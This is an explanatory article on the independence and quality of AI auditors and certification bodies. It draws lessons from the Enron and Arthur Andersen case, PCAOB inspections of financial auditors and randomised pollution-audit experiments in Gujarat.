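# Independence and Quality of AI Auditors and Safety Certification Bodies

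## What an audit certifies and what makes an auditor trustworthy

An AI audit is a structured check of whether an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, meets stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. Lawmakers have begun to require these audits, and companies buy them to reassure customers, investors and insurers. Most of the vocabulary of AI auditing comes from older kinds of checking, especially the auditing of company accounts and the safety certification of products such as aircraft and medical devices.

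Every audit involves at least three parties. The auditor examines an organisation, called the auditee, and the relying party is anyone who acts on the conclusion, such as a regulator, a customer, an investor or a member of the public. Relying parties can rarely repeat the work, because the auditee holds most of the evidence (training records, incident logs, unreleased models). They see a short report or a certificate, so they have to judge the auditor instead.

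### The vocabulary of checking

The most widely shared definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards organisations publish jointly. It defines an audit as gathering relevant information about something and evaluating that information objectively to determine how far the thing audited meets specified requirements. Someone has to set the requirements first so that the auditor knows what information to collect. Certification is a third party's statement that a product, person or organisation has met the requirements. Accreditation is also a third-party statement, made by a higher body, that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent.

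In AI, an evaluation usually means a test of what a model can do or tends to do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, uses the word more broadly to include the study of organisations. The narrow sense makes it easier to distinguish evaluations from audits. An evaluation may supply some of the evidence for an audit, but a model can do well on every test while its developer stores it on badly secured servers.

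A certificate covers only the requirements that the audit tested. The facial recognition company Clearview AI once advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, citing a test method from the American Civil Liberties Union. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this result had no bearing on the legal and ethical objections to how the company had gathered its face data. A wider audit would have to ask more questions, such as those listed in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of guidance from the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency. These include whether the system suits its purpose, whether its data are of adequate quality, and whether someone with real authority who had no part in building the system reviews it internally. However, one organisation told the agency that if auditors are to be liable for false assurance, their questions should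 be as close as possible to yes or no, and few of the listed questions are.

Auditors also sort checks by who performs them. In a first-party check, a company examines its own product, as many in-house AI ethics teams do. In a second-party check, a customer or someone the customer hires examines it. For example, a city might test facial recognition software for bias before buying it. In a third-party check, the examining body is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. Raji and colleagues give the example of Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar.

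The boundaries between first-, second- and third-party audits are not firm. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is doing a first-party check, though many people would call the consultant a third party. Experts also disagree about where regulators belong. Raji and colleagues count the US Food and Drug Administration's review of a medical AI tool as a third-party audit, whereas ISO/IEC lists consumer-protection regulators among the second parties because they represent users. Readers can therefore learn little from an audit's label unless they also know who chose the auditor, who paid, and who controlled what the auditor could publish.

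Self-assessment still has some value. NTIA noted in 2024 that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones and benefited from access to the relevant material. But it objected that organisations may judge themselves less strictly than an outsider would, and that they often keep the results private.

### Finding a fault and reporting it

The usual definition of audit quality comes from accounting research. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined it as the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Written out for any kind of audit:

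audit quality = (chance of finding a serious fault) × (chance of reporting it, once found)

The first factor depends on competence and access. An auditor who knows little about machine learning will miss faults that a specialist would find. A specialist will also miss faults if they can only send questions to a finished model and read the answers. This is called black-box access, and most current third-party evaluations are limited to it, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. The second factor depends on independence, meaning whether the auditor can report bad news without suffering for it.

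Audit quality is the product of an auditor's ability to find problems and willingness to report them, so if either is missing, quality is zero. Even a highly skilled auditor adds nothing by this measure if they never report unwelcome findings.

The phrase about the market also matters, because outsiders cannot observe either factor directly and have to rely on signs. DeAngelo argued that an audit firm's size is one such sign, because a large firm has more business to lose if it is found to have kept quiet for one client. *Measuring audit quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, sets DeAngelo's definition beside a later one from DeFond and Zhang (2014), in which higher quality means greater assurance of high-quality financial reporting. The later definition allows for degrees, while DeAngelo's treats a breach as either present or absent. DeAngelo's is easier to calculate with when assessing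 what a certificate is worth.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which writes the auditing standards for US government bodies, distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. Independence of mind, which other standards call independence in fact, is a state of mind in which the auditor works free of influences that would compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance is the absence of circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt the auditor's independence of mind.

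An older standard on the website of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, gives the example of an auditor who is also a director of the company under audit. Such a person might be honest, but the public would still be unlikely to accept the result, because the auditor would be checking decisions he or she had helped to make. The same applies to an auditor with a large shareholding in the client.

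Conversely, an auditor who owns no shares in the company, has no relatives on its staff and has never worked there may still soften a finding in the hope of getting next year's contract.

Nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, so rules on independence mostly govern ties that outsiders can see. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* modernised its rules on the investments that auditors and their family members hold in audit clients, and on their employment relationships with those clients. An equivalent rule for AI would have to cover shares in the developer, job offers from it, and perhaps free access to its models. Compliance with such rules is evidence that an auditor is independent in fact, but weaker evidence when the main pressure on the auditor is one the rules don't cover.

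### What a certificate is worth

An example shows how much audit quality matters to someone who sees only the certificate. Suppose that 100 AI systems come up for certification, that 20 are seriously deficient, and that sound systems always pass.

If 20 of 100 systems are deficient, an auditor with a quality of 0.9 stops 18 of them and certifies the other 2 along with the 80 sound systems, so 2 of the 82 certified systems (2.4%) are deficient. An auditor who finds 80% of serious deficiencies but reports only half of those has a quality of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. This auditor stops 8 deficient systems and certifies 12, so 12 of the 92 certified systems (13%) are deficient. Without an audit, the share would be 20%.

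The weaker auditor is no fool, and catches four deficiencies in five. The damage comes from the silence afterwards.

Now suppose the developer of a deficient system can go auditor shopping. After a refusal it can try a second auditor and then a third, and it discloses only the certificate it finally gets. The system then stays off the market only if all three auditors refuse it. With a quality of 0.9, the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so roughly 5.4 of the 20 deficient systems get certified. With a quality of 0.4, the chance is 0.064, and about 18.7 get certified.

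| Audit quality | Deficient share of certified systems, one auditor | Deficient share, up to three auditors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4% (2 of 82) | about 6% (5.4 of 85.4) |
| 0.4 | 13% (12 of 92) | about 19% (18.7 of 98.7) |
| No audit | 20% (20 of 100) | 20% |

The deficient share among certified systems is *d*(1 − *qⁿ*) / (1 − *d qⁿ*), where *d* is the share of deficient systems at the start, *q* is the audit quality and *n* is the number of auditors a developer may try. Shopping among auditors removes nearly all the value of the weaker audit and more than doubles the risk that remains after the stronger one.

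These figures assume that sound systems always pass, that all deficient systems are equally easy to catch, and that the auditors err independently. They also assume that developers do not repair faults after a refusal, although prompting repairs is one of the main purposes of auditing, and that relying parties never hear about refusals. If the weaker auditor wrongly refused a tenth of sound systems, the 13% would rise to about 14%. If all three auditors missed the same faults because they ran the same tests, a developer would gain little from trying a second, and the shares would stay closer to the one-auditor column. But if the auditors differed in their willingness to report the faults they found, a developer could still gain by looking for one that would keep quiet.

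The failure rate among certified systems also depends heavily on the starting share of deficient systems, which was 20% here. If only 5 of the 100 systems were deficient, the weak auditor would certify 98 systems, 3 of them deficient. That failure rate of about 3% is close to the strong auditor's rate when 20 systems were deficient. A low failure rate may therefore reflect good auditors or just good systems.

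The quality of financial audits is in dispute. PCAOB inspections have found a deficiency rate of 46%, which the board's chair called "unacceptably high". Yet Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, judged the accuracy of audit opinions to be extraordinarily high. They estimated that the market value lost around the disclosure of material restatements, the later corrections of seriously wrong accounts, was about 0.025% of average annual market value. These findings can both be true, because if most companies keep sound books, a careless audit will usually still reach the right opinion. Restatements also reveal only the errors that somebody eventually found. Rajgopal and colleagues faced a similar limit when they collected allegations of poor audit work from enforcement releases and lawsuits, which cover only failures that came to light. Inferring audit quality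 from outcomes will be even harder for AI systems, because the record is shorter and there is less agreement on what counts as a serious deficiency.

### Form and substance

When outcomes are hard to see, auditors tend to look at paperwork. For example, a developer may have a written procedure for safety incidents that names the person who receives reports, sets a deadline for passing them upward, and lists the managers who may withdraw a model. An auditor can confirm that the document covers each required point and record a pass without checking whether the procedure catches incidents.

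Checking the substance takes different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists process documents as only one of many sources that a developer might open to an auditor, along with system logs, escalation threads, user complaints, staff interviews, and walkthroughs in which the auditor follows a piece of work from start to finish. An auditor could pick a dozen serious user complaints and trace whether each one reached the incident log, who read it, and what changed. But an auditor can't learn from a log of twelve well-handled incidents about a thirteenth that no one entered. Confirming that an auditee has left out nothing important is difficult, and *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this the "completeness problem."

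In DeAngelo's terms, an audit of form alone has a low chance of finding the fault, and it gets there without anybody lying.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made the best-known argument that audits drift in this direction, first in a 1994 paper and then in a 1997 book, *The Audit Society*. The book set out to explain why auditing had spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. On Power's account, auditors cannot observe most of what an organisation does, so they examine its system for monitoring itself. Organisations respond by reshaping their work into something an auditor can check. Submitting to an audit then gives an organisation legitimacy, regardless of what the audit does in practice. The public expects more assurance than auditors give, and Power thought this mismatch was useful to both auditors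 and regulators, because auditors collect fees that match the high expectations and regulators appear to have matters under control.

Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, replied that Power had avoided the evidence. She cited a comparison of public sector management in eight countries by Hood and colleagues (2004), who found that the role of audit had, if anything, declined. She also objected that Power had left out the people who would gain from audits that work, such as employees and creditors who could have cut their losses had an auditor warned them earlier. Finally, she pointed to audits that did report unwelcome findings. In 1997, the accounting firm Ernst & Young disclosed that workers at a Nike factory in Vietnam faced lethal dangers, in an audit that Nike had paid for.

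Maltby's reply seriously weakens the claim that auditing everywhere undermines its own purpose. Power has since partly shifted his position. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, accepted that auditing may add value as well as subvert it, and Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, addressed the criticism that he had chosen his cases to fit the thesis. The narrower point about method holds up better. Checking a document takes less time and money than checking a practice, so an auditor short of either has a standing reason to prefer the document. How much that preference shapes an audit probably depends on who sets the criteria and who oversees the auditor.

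### How far AI auditing has got

AI auditing has few of the safeguards that would restrain such a preference. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed the literature on system integration audits, a type of AI audit that examines how the parts of a system work with each other, with other systems and with their surroundings. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. They used aerospace as their benchmark, where certification requires independent external auditors, a systematic process under a recognised standard, and tests of the whole system.

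Most of the audits in the 58 documents had no external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Fewer than half used the word "auditor". Nearly three quarters took an internal approach, which Davis and colleagues link to employees having access to the data and the model that outsiders often lack. Almost two thirds proposed a way of auditing without applying an existing one. The documents described more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities, from accuracy to trust, so two systems could each pass an "AI audit" and have almost nothing in common.

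The review's scope limits how far its findings generalise. Its searches date from November 2024 and covered mainly academic databases, so it probably misses much commercial practice and everything since. It also concerns a specialised kind of audit that needs several companies to cooperate at once, which makes outside access harder to get than for a single developer's model.

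## Enron, Arthur Andersen and the public inspection of financial auditors

Financial auditors in the United States have worked for more than twenty years under most of the safeguards that AI auditing lacks. Many of those safeguards were a response to the collapse of the energy company Enron, then the seventh-largest publicly traded company in the country, which declared bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five big accounting firms, had approved Enron's accounts year after year. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted what auditors could sell to their clients and created a public body to inspect them.

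### How Andersen came to approve the accounts

Enron kept debts and losses out of its published accounts by moving them into partnerships and shell companies. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran some of the partnerships and profited from their deals with Enron. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), Andersen was "actively involved" in devising the structures that made the deception possible. Its auditors were therefore reviewing arrangements their own firm had helped to build.

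Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for consulting, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in The Globalist's *Enron Engulfs America*. Andersen also did internal audit work for Enron, meaning the checks that a company normally runs on itself. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations faulted Enron's directors for allowing one firm to do all of this (*The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse*, 2002). If Andersen had refused to sign Enron's accounts, it would have risked losing the consulting income as well as the audit fee.

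In 1997 Andersen's staff found errors and proposed corrections that came to nearly half of Enron's net income for the year. Enron declined to make them, and Andersen signed the accounts anyway, calling the errors "immaterial", or too small to matter to a reader. In DeAngelo's terms, Andersen had a high chance of finding the fault but almost no chance of reporting it.

Enron also employed former Andersen staff, including its chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, and Sherron Watkins, the executive who warned both Enron's chairman and Andersen about the off-the-books deals in August 2001. Members of the audit team had offices in Enron's building, and they could expect to negotiate with former colleagues and perhaps to join them one day.

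Andersen had a group of technical specialists who ruled on hard accounting questions. One of them, Carl Bass, objected to several of Enron's accounting treatments. The Houston team went ahead against his advice, and in early 2001, after Enron complained about him, Andersen took him off Enron matters. That February, Andersen's partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest, estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and concluded that they could manage the risk, according to documents described by Fox News (2015).

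Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million on 16 October 2001. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) opened an inquiry the next day, and Enron told its auditors at Arthur Andersen about it on 19 October. According to Democracy Now!'s report at the time, *Money and Connections Bought Enron Power*, Andersen later said that the partner in charge of the Enron audit had then ordered staff to destroy thousands of documents and emails, and fired him. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. Andersen gave up its licences, and its rivals bought most of its practices. The collapse put 28,000 people out of work, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*.

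The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions about criminal intent were flawed, but this came too late to revive the firm. Neither the conviction nor its reversal was a ruling on the quality of the audits, since the charge concerned the shredding of documents. Andersen's collapse left only four firms large enough to audit the biggest companies, which makes it harder for any government to close another.

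### The remedies in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The ban on consulting addresses the most visible of these pressures. An auditor may no longer sell an audit client bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, outsourced internal audit or several other services. This removes much of the income an auditor could lose by disagreeing with a client, and it stops auditors from checking their own work. The Senate subcommittee had recommended barring all consulting for audit clients, but Congress banned only specific services. Auditors may still give tax advice if the client's directors approve it beforehand.

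Even the narrower rule is hard to follow. When the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspected the accounting firm EY in 2025, the most common apparent breaches of the independence rules involved financial relationships, employment relationships, non-audit services, and tax services for people with a role in overseeing a client's financial reporting.

The Act also took the choice of auditor away from managers. An audit committee of directors who are independent of management must now hire the auditor, set its fee and oversee its work, so a finance chief can no longer dismiss an auditor for asking awkward questions. However, the company still pays the fee, and an audit committee can also fail. Enron had an audit committee, chaired by a former accounting professor. Andersen briefed Enron's board on areas of high-risk accounting, and the Senate subcommittee concluded that the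 directors had knowingly allowed the company to use it.

To limit familiarity with the client, the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over after five years. A partner whose career depends on one large client has a personal reason to keep that client happy, and a successor can correct a past mistake without admitting a personal error. The audit firm may stay for decades, however, so the new partner still shares the firm's interest in the fee.

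The Act imposes a cooling-off period to make auditors less tempted by the prospect of a job with the client. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. The restriction is modest, and it would not have applied to Causey, the best-known case of the problem, because he had joined Enron about ten years before it failed.

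Congress responded to the shredding by setting prison terms of up to 20 years for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation. It also told the new board to require auditors to keep their working papers for seven years.

The PCAOB was the largest change. Until 2002 the big firms mostly reviewed each other, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review shortly after Enron's bankruptcy. The rules on consulting, rotation and hiring reduce an auditor's reasons to stay silent, but someone outside the firm still has to inspect the audit file to determine whether a particular audit was any good.

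### How an inspection works

Over 1,600 accounting firms are registered with the PCAOB. In 2024 its staff inspected more than 230 of them and reviewed over 900 audits, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin*. The board inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

The inspectors first choose which completed audits to review, and which parts of them, and the firm cannot influence the choice. According to the PCAOB's guide to its 2026 procedures, staff select some audits at random and others by risk, and concentrate on complex areas, large items in the accounts, and areas where auditors have repeatedly made mistakes. The inspectors then read the audit team's working papers, which record what the team tested and what evidence it obtained, and interview the people who did the work.

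If something looks deficient, the inspectors discuss it with the firm and may ask for more documents. If they still see a problem, they describe it in a comment form, and the firm may reply in writing. The board then decides what goes into its report. The firm sees a draft, has 30 days to contest it, and can then ask the SEC to review the board's findings.

Part I of the report is public, though it identifies the audited companies only by letter. Section I.A lists the most serious cases, in which the firm signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. Section I.B covers other breaches of auditing standards, and Section I.C covers independence. Part II describes weaknesses in the firm's own quality control. The Act requires the board to keep these secret for 12 months, and permanently if the firm fixes them to the board's satisfaction in that time. Otherwise the board publishes them,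 as the PCAOB (2026) did with two earlier reports in September. The threat of publication gives firms a reason to fix the weaknesses, but the secrecy leaves investors uninformed for a year or permanently.

Sanctions for an inspection finding require a separate disciplinary process. Inspectors may refer a case to the PCAOB's enforcement division, the SEC or prosecutors. In 2025 the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors, down from 51 the year before, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, as Bloomberg Law reported in *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

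Inspectors see only what the auditor kept and what the company published. They have no direct access to the company's managers or books. They can establish that an auditor lacked evidence for an opinion, but they often cannot determine whether the opinion was wrong.

Audit firms do not choose their inspector, the PCAOB, and they supply little of its money. Public companies and broker-dealers fund it through a compulsory fee set up by the Act, and Congress contributes nothing. The fee totals $306 million for 2026, of which public companies owe $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. This arrangement protects the board from the audit firms and is one reason several writers want a similar body for AI. It does not protect the board from the SEC, which appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

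### What the deficiency rates measure

The PCAOB's most quoted statistic is the share of inspected audits with a finding in section I.A. Across all firms, that share was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board published the 2025 results for the six largest firms in August 2026, and *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) compares them with those of earlier years.

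| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Inspection results are worse for audits of brokerage firms. Inspectors found faults in 66% of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

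Inspectors look mainly where they expect trouble, so these figures do not show how many audits in general are deficient. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) gives separate counts for audits chosen for their risk and audits chosen in other ways, mostly at random. In the 2023 to 2025 inspections, staff found serious deficiencies in 39 of the 139 EY audits chosen for risk (28%) and in 4 of the 48 others (8%). Four cases are too few for a precise estimate (the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 20%), but the headline rate probably overstates how often an ordinary EY audit falls short.

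Inspections also miss some deficient audits, because inspectors read only parts of each file and do not try to find every fault. The mix of audits inspected varies by year and by firm, so the PCAOB warns against simple comparisons.

A deficient audit does not necessarily mean that the accounts are false. Inspection led EY to change its opinion in four of its 40 audits with serious deficiencies in 2023 and 2024. In one of those four, the company had to restate its financial statements. In the other three, the correction concerned the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors in the accounts. These counts fit Doxey and colleagues' finding that audit opinions are nearly always accurate.

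### Whether inspection improves audits

A falling deficiency rate is weak evidence that inspection works, because the inspectors produce the figure. Comparing inspected and uninspected auditors on measures the inspectors do not control gives better evidence.

Auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States have to register with the PCAOB, but for years some governments, including China's and several in Europe, refused to let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors in those countries with auditors in countries that allowed inspections. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients also showed less sign of adjusting their reported profits to look better.

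The design is limited because countries that admit foreign inspectors may differ in other ways, and auditors may have issued more warnings partly because they were nervous. However, it is harder to attribute the whole result to caution because three measures moved in the same direction, including reported profits, which come from the client rather than the auditor.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) examined how investors responded to the inspection regime. The regime reached American companies at different times, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended, so the study could compare companies already under it with those not yet under it. Share prices responded more strongly to earnings announcements once the regime applied, which suggests that investors trusted the numbers more but is only indirect evidence about their accuracy.

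Part of the effect may have come from auditors leaving the market. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, counted more than 600 small audit firms that stopped auditing public companies after the Act. These firms had been of lower quality than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to be warned by the next auditor that they might not survive. Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that the prospect of inspection changes what auditors do, but weaker evidence of how many frauds it has prevented.

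### Failures after the reform

In 2015, after a run of poor inspection results, KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential inspection plans with him. Over the next two years, senior KPMG partners obtained lists of the audits that the board was about to inspect, partly from a contact still at the board, and had staff review and improve the working papers before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in 2017 after a partner reported it inside the firm. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's charges, which also covered cheating by its staff on internal training exams.

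The cooling-off rule did not apply because it covers auditors who go to work for clients, not inspectors who go to work for auditors. The affair also shows that inspections depend heavily on surprise. Once KPMG had the list, good results on those files did not indicate the quality of the rest of its work, much as a high score on an AI evaluation means little if the developer had the questions in advance.

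EY's failure at Wirecard was more basic. EY's German firm approved the accounts of Wirecard, a payments company, for about a decade. In June 2020 it refused to sign the 2019 accounts because €1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold in Asian bank accounts could not be found. For several years EY had accepted documents from Wirecard and a trustee as proof of such balances without asking the bank directly. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. Wirecard's shares traded in Frankfurt, so the case is not evidence against PCAOB inspections. It does show that a firm can omit a check taught to trainees even when it is large and has a reputation to lose, which DeAngelo argued are signs of quality.

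BF Borgers, a small firm in Colorado, was registered with the PCAOB and subject to its inspections. In May 2024 the SEC charged the firm and its owner with fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings. According to the SEC, staff had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accepted a permanent ban from practising before the SEC.

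An inspector who works from the auditor's files has difficulty catching this kind of fraud quickly, because the auditor has fabricated the files. The sham audits in the SEC's case ran from early 2021 to mid-2023. Asking the client whether the meetings happened would be a more direct test, but PCAOB inspectors have no direct access to a client's management.

### The attempt to fold the board into the SEC

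Congress nearly abolished the board in 2025. On 30 April the House Financial Services Committee approved a clause that would have closed it and moved its work to the SEC within a year. The House passed the clause on 22 May, as part of a large budget bill, by 215 votes to 214. On 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the clause changed policy, not the budget, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. The clause would therefore have needed 60 votes in the Senate, which dropped it.

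The SEC then used its existing powers to force out the board's chair in July 2025 and later replace every member but one. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor. CFO Dive reported that the SEC approved a 2026 budget of $362 million for the board, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52%. In June 2026 the board proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would have required the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control. By August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

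Starling Insights' *Modernizing US PCAOB Audit Inspections* (2026) describes how the new leadership also wants inspectors to spend less effort on individual audits and more on firms' systems of quality control. There is a case for inspecting these systems first, because a weak one can lower the quality of hundreds of audits that inspectors never review. But this is also the shift from substance to form that Michael Power described, and individual audit files remain the best evidence of whether a system works.

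The sharp fall in the Big Four's deficiency rate became public during these changes. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer in the board's Office of General Counsel, is sceptical in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% for 2025, but the actual rate was 8%. He calculates a chance of about 1 in 14,000 that luck alone explains the drop from 2024.

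Kramer also noticed that the four reports had dates spread over nine weeks, with EY's last, whereas the previous round's reports all had the same date. He thinks the most likely reason is that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings its staff had proposed, though he admits this is speculation about a confidential process.

Some of the improvement is probably real, because the acting chair was already describing better preliminary results for the largest firms in 2025, before the new chair took office (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, 2025). It is impossible to tell how much from the published reports, since softer inspections would produce the same low number as better audits. Kramer suggests that the audit committees of the Big Four's clients ask to see the draft findings, which the firms are free to show them.

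The PCAOB remains a separate body. In November 2026 it adopted a strategic plan that runs to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The budget still needs the SEC's approval.

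## Experiments on who chooses and pays the auditor

Even under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a company still picks and pays its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the audited company does neither, in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. They ran it with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 industrial plants, and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. At the time, they knew of no market in which someone other than the audited party hired the auditor.

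### The market for pollution audits

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the category that the experiment later covered, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited for about a day three times a year, took air and water samples, and sent its report to the plant and the board.

The court had foreseen conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports.

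These safeguards achieved little. Proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800). Plants reported paying an average of 24,000, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, many auditors must have skipped samples and made up readings. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished on the grounds that the board did not follow up on them.

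### What the experiment changed

The study covered all 473 small and medium-sized plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new scheme for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old rules.

Under the new scheme, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper sampling and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then visited the plants unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks. The colleges could not audit plants of this category themselves, so they did not compete with the firms they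 checked.

In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees per audit.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect it. The researchers could then compare reported with actual pollution in both groups, which PCAOB inspectors can rarely do for company accounts.

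### False readings and real pollution

The clearest sign that auditors invented readings was in the data on airborne particles, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% above it. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

Readings can bunch just under a limit even when auditors report honestly. Plants may spend just enough on filters to comply, or the regulator may have set the limit near what most plants already emitted. Either way, the back-check readings would have bunched there too, but they were widely scattered. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because writing down a number just under the limit took less work than measuring and documenting a very low one.

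Across all the pollutants, the final season of audits compares with the back-checks as follows.

| Readings within the legal limit | Plant hired the auditor | Auditor assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | about 85% | about 67% |
| According to the back-check | about 56% | about 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new scheme therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Assuming auditors never reported a violation that did not exist, audit quality in DeAngelo's terms, here the share of readings over the limit that auditors reported, was about 35% for auditors hired by plants and about 86% for those assigned at random. The assigned auditors still invented some readings, since 39% of their particle readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

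Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in 2010 worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported higher pollution at plants it was assigned to than at plants that hired it. This is strong evidence that the old system lacked independence more than competence, because a firm brought the same expertise to both kinds of plant.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the estimate, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11, though the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

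The plants that cleaned up in response to accurate reports were mostly far above the limit, so the share of readings within it hardly changed. These plants had the most reason to clean up, because the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The researchers tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

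### Which part of the package worked

The experiment tested random assignment, pooled fees and back-checks as one package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. With only 473 plants, the researchers could not have measured each part's effect precisely. They also doubted that the parts would work alone. An auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings if nobody checked, and back-checks would be less effective if a reputation for leniency still won auditors contracts.

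The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at the treatment plants had been falling during 2009, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump in the control group. This suggests that the bonus improved accuracy further, although something else could have changed at the same time. The bonus cannot explain the whole effect, because the assigned auditors had already been reporting higher pollution in the first year.

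The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Auditors reported more accurately at control plants when the colleges had recently back-checked their work at such plants through surprise visits.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013), a study of car emissions tests in New York State, helps to isolate the effect of letting customers choose their auditor. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, and audits the garages, but drivers choose which garage to use. The study covered 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, so a garage that failed a car could lose repair work worth far more than the test fee.

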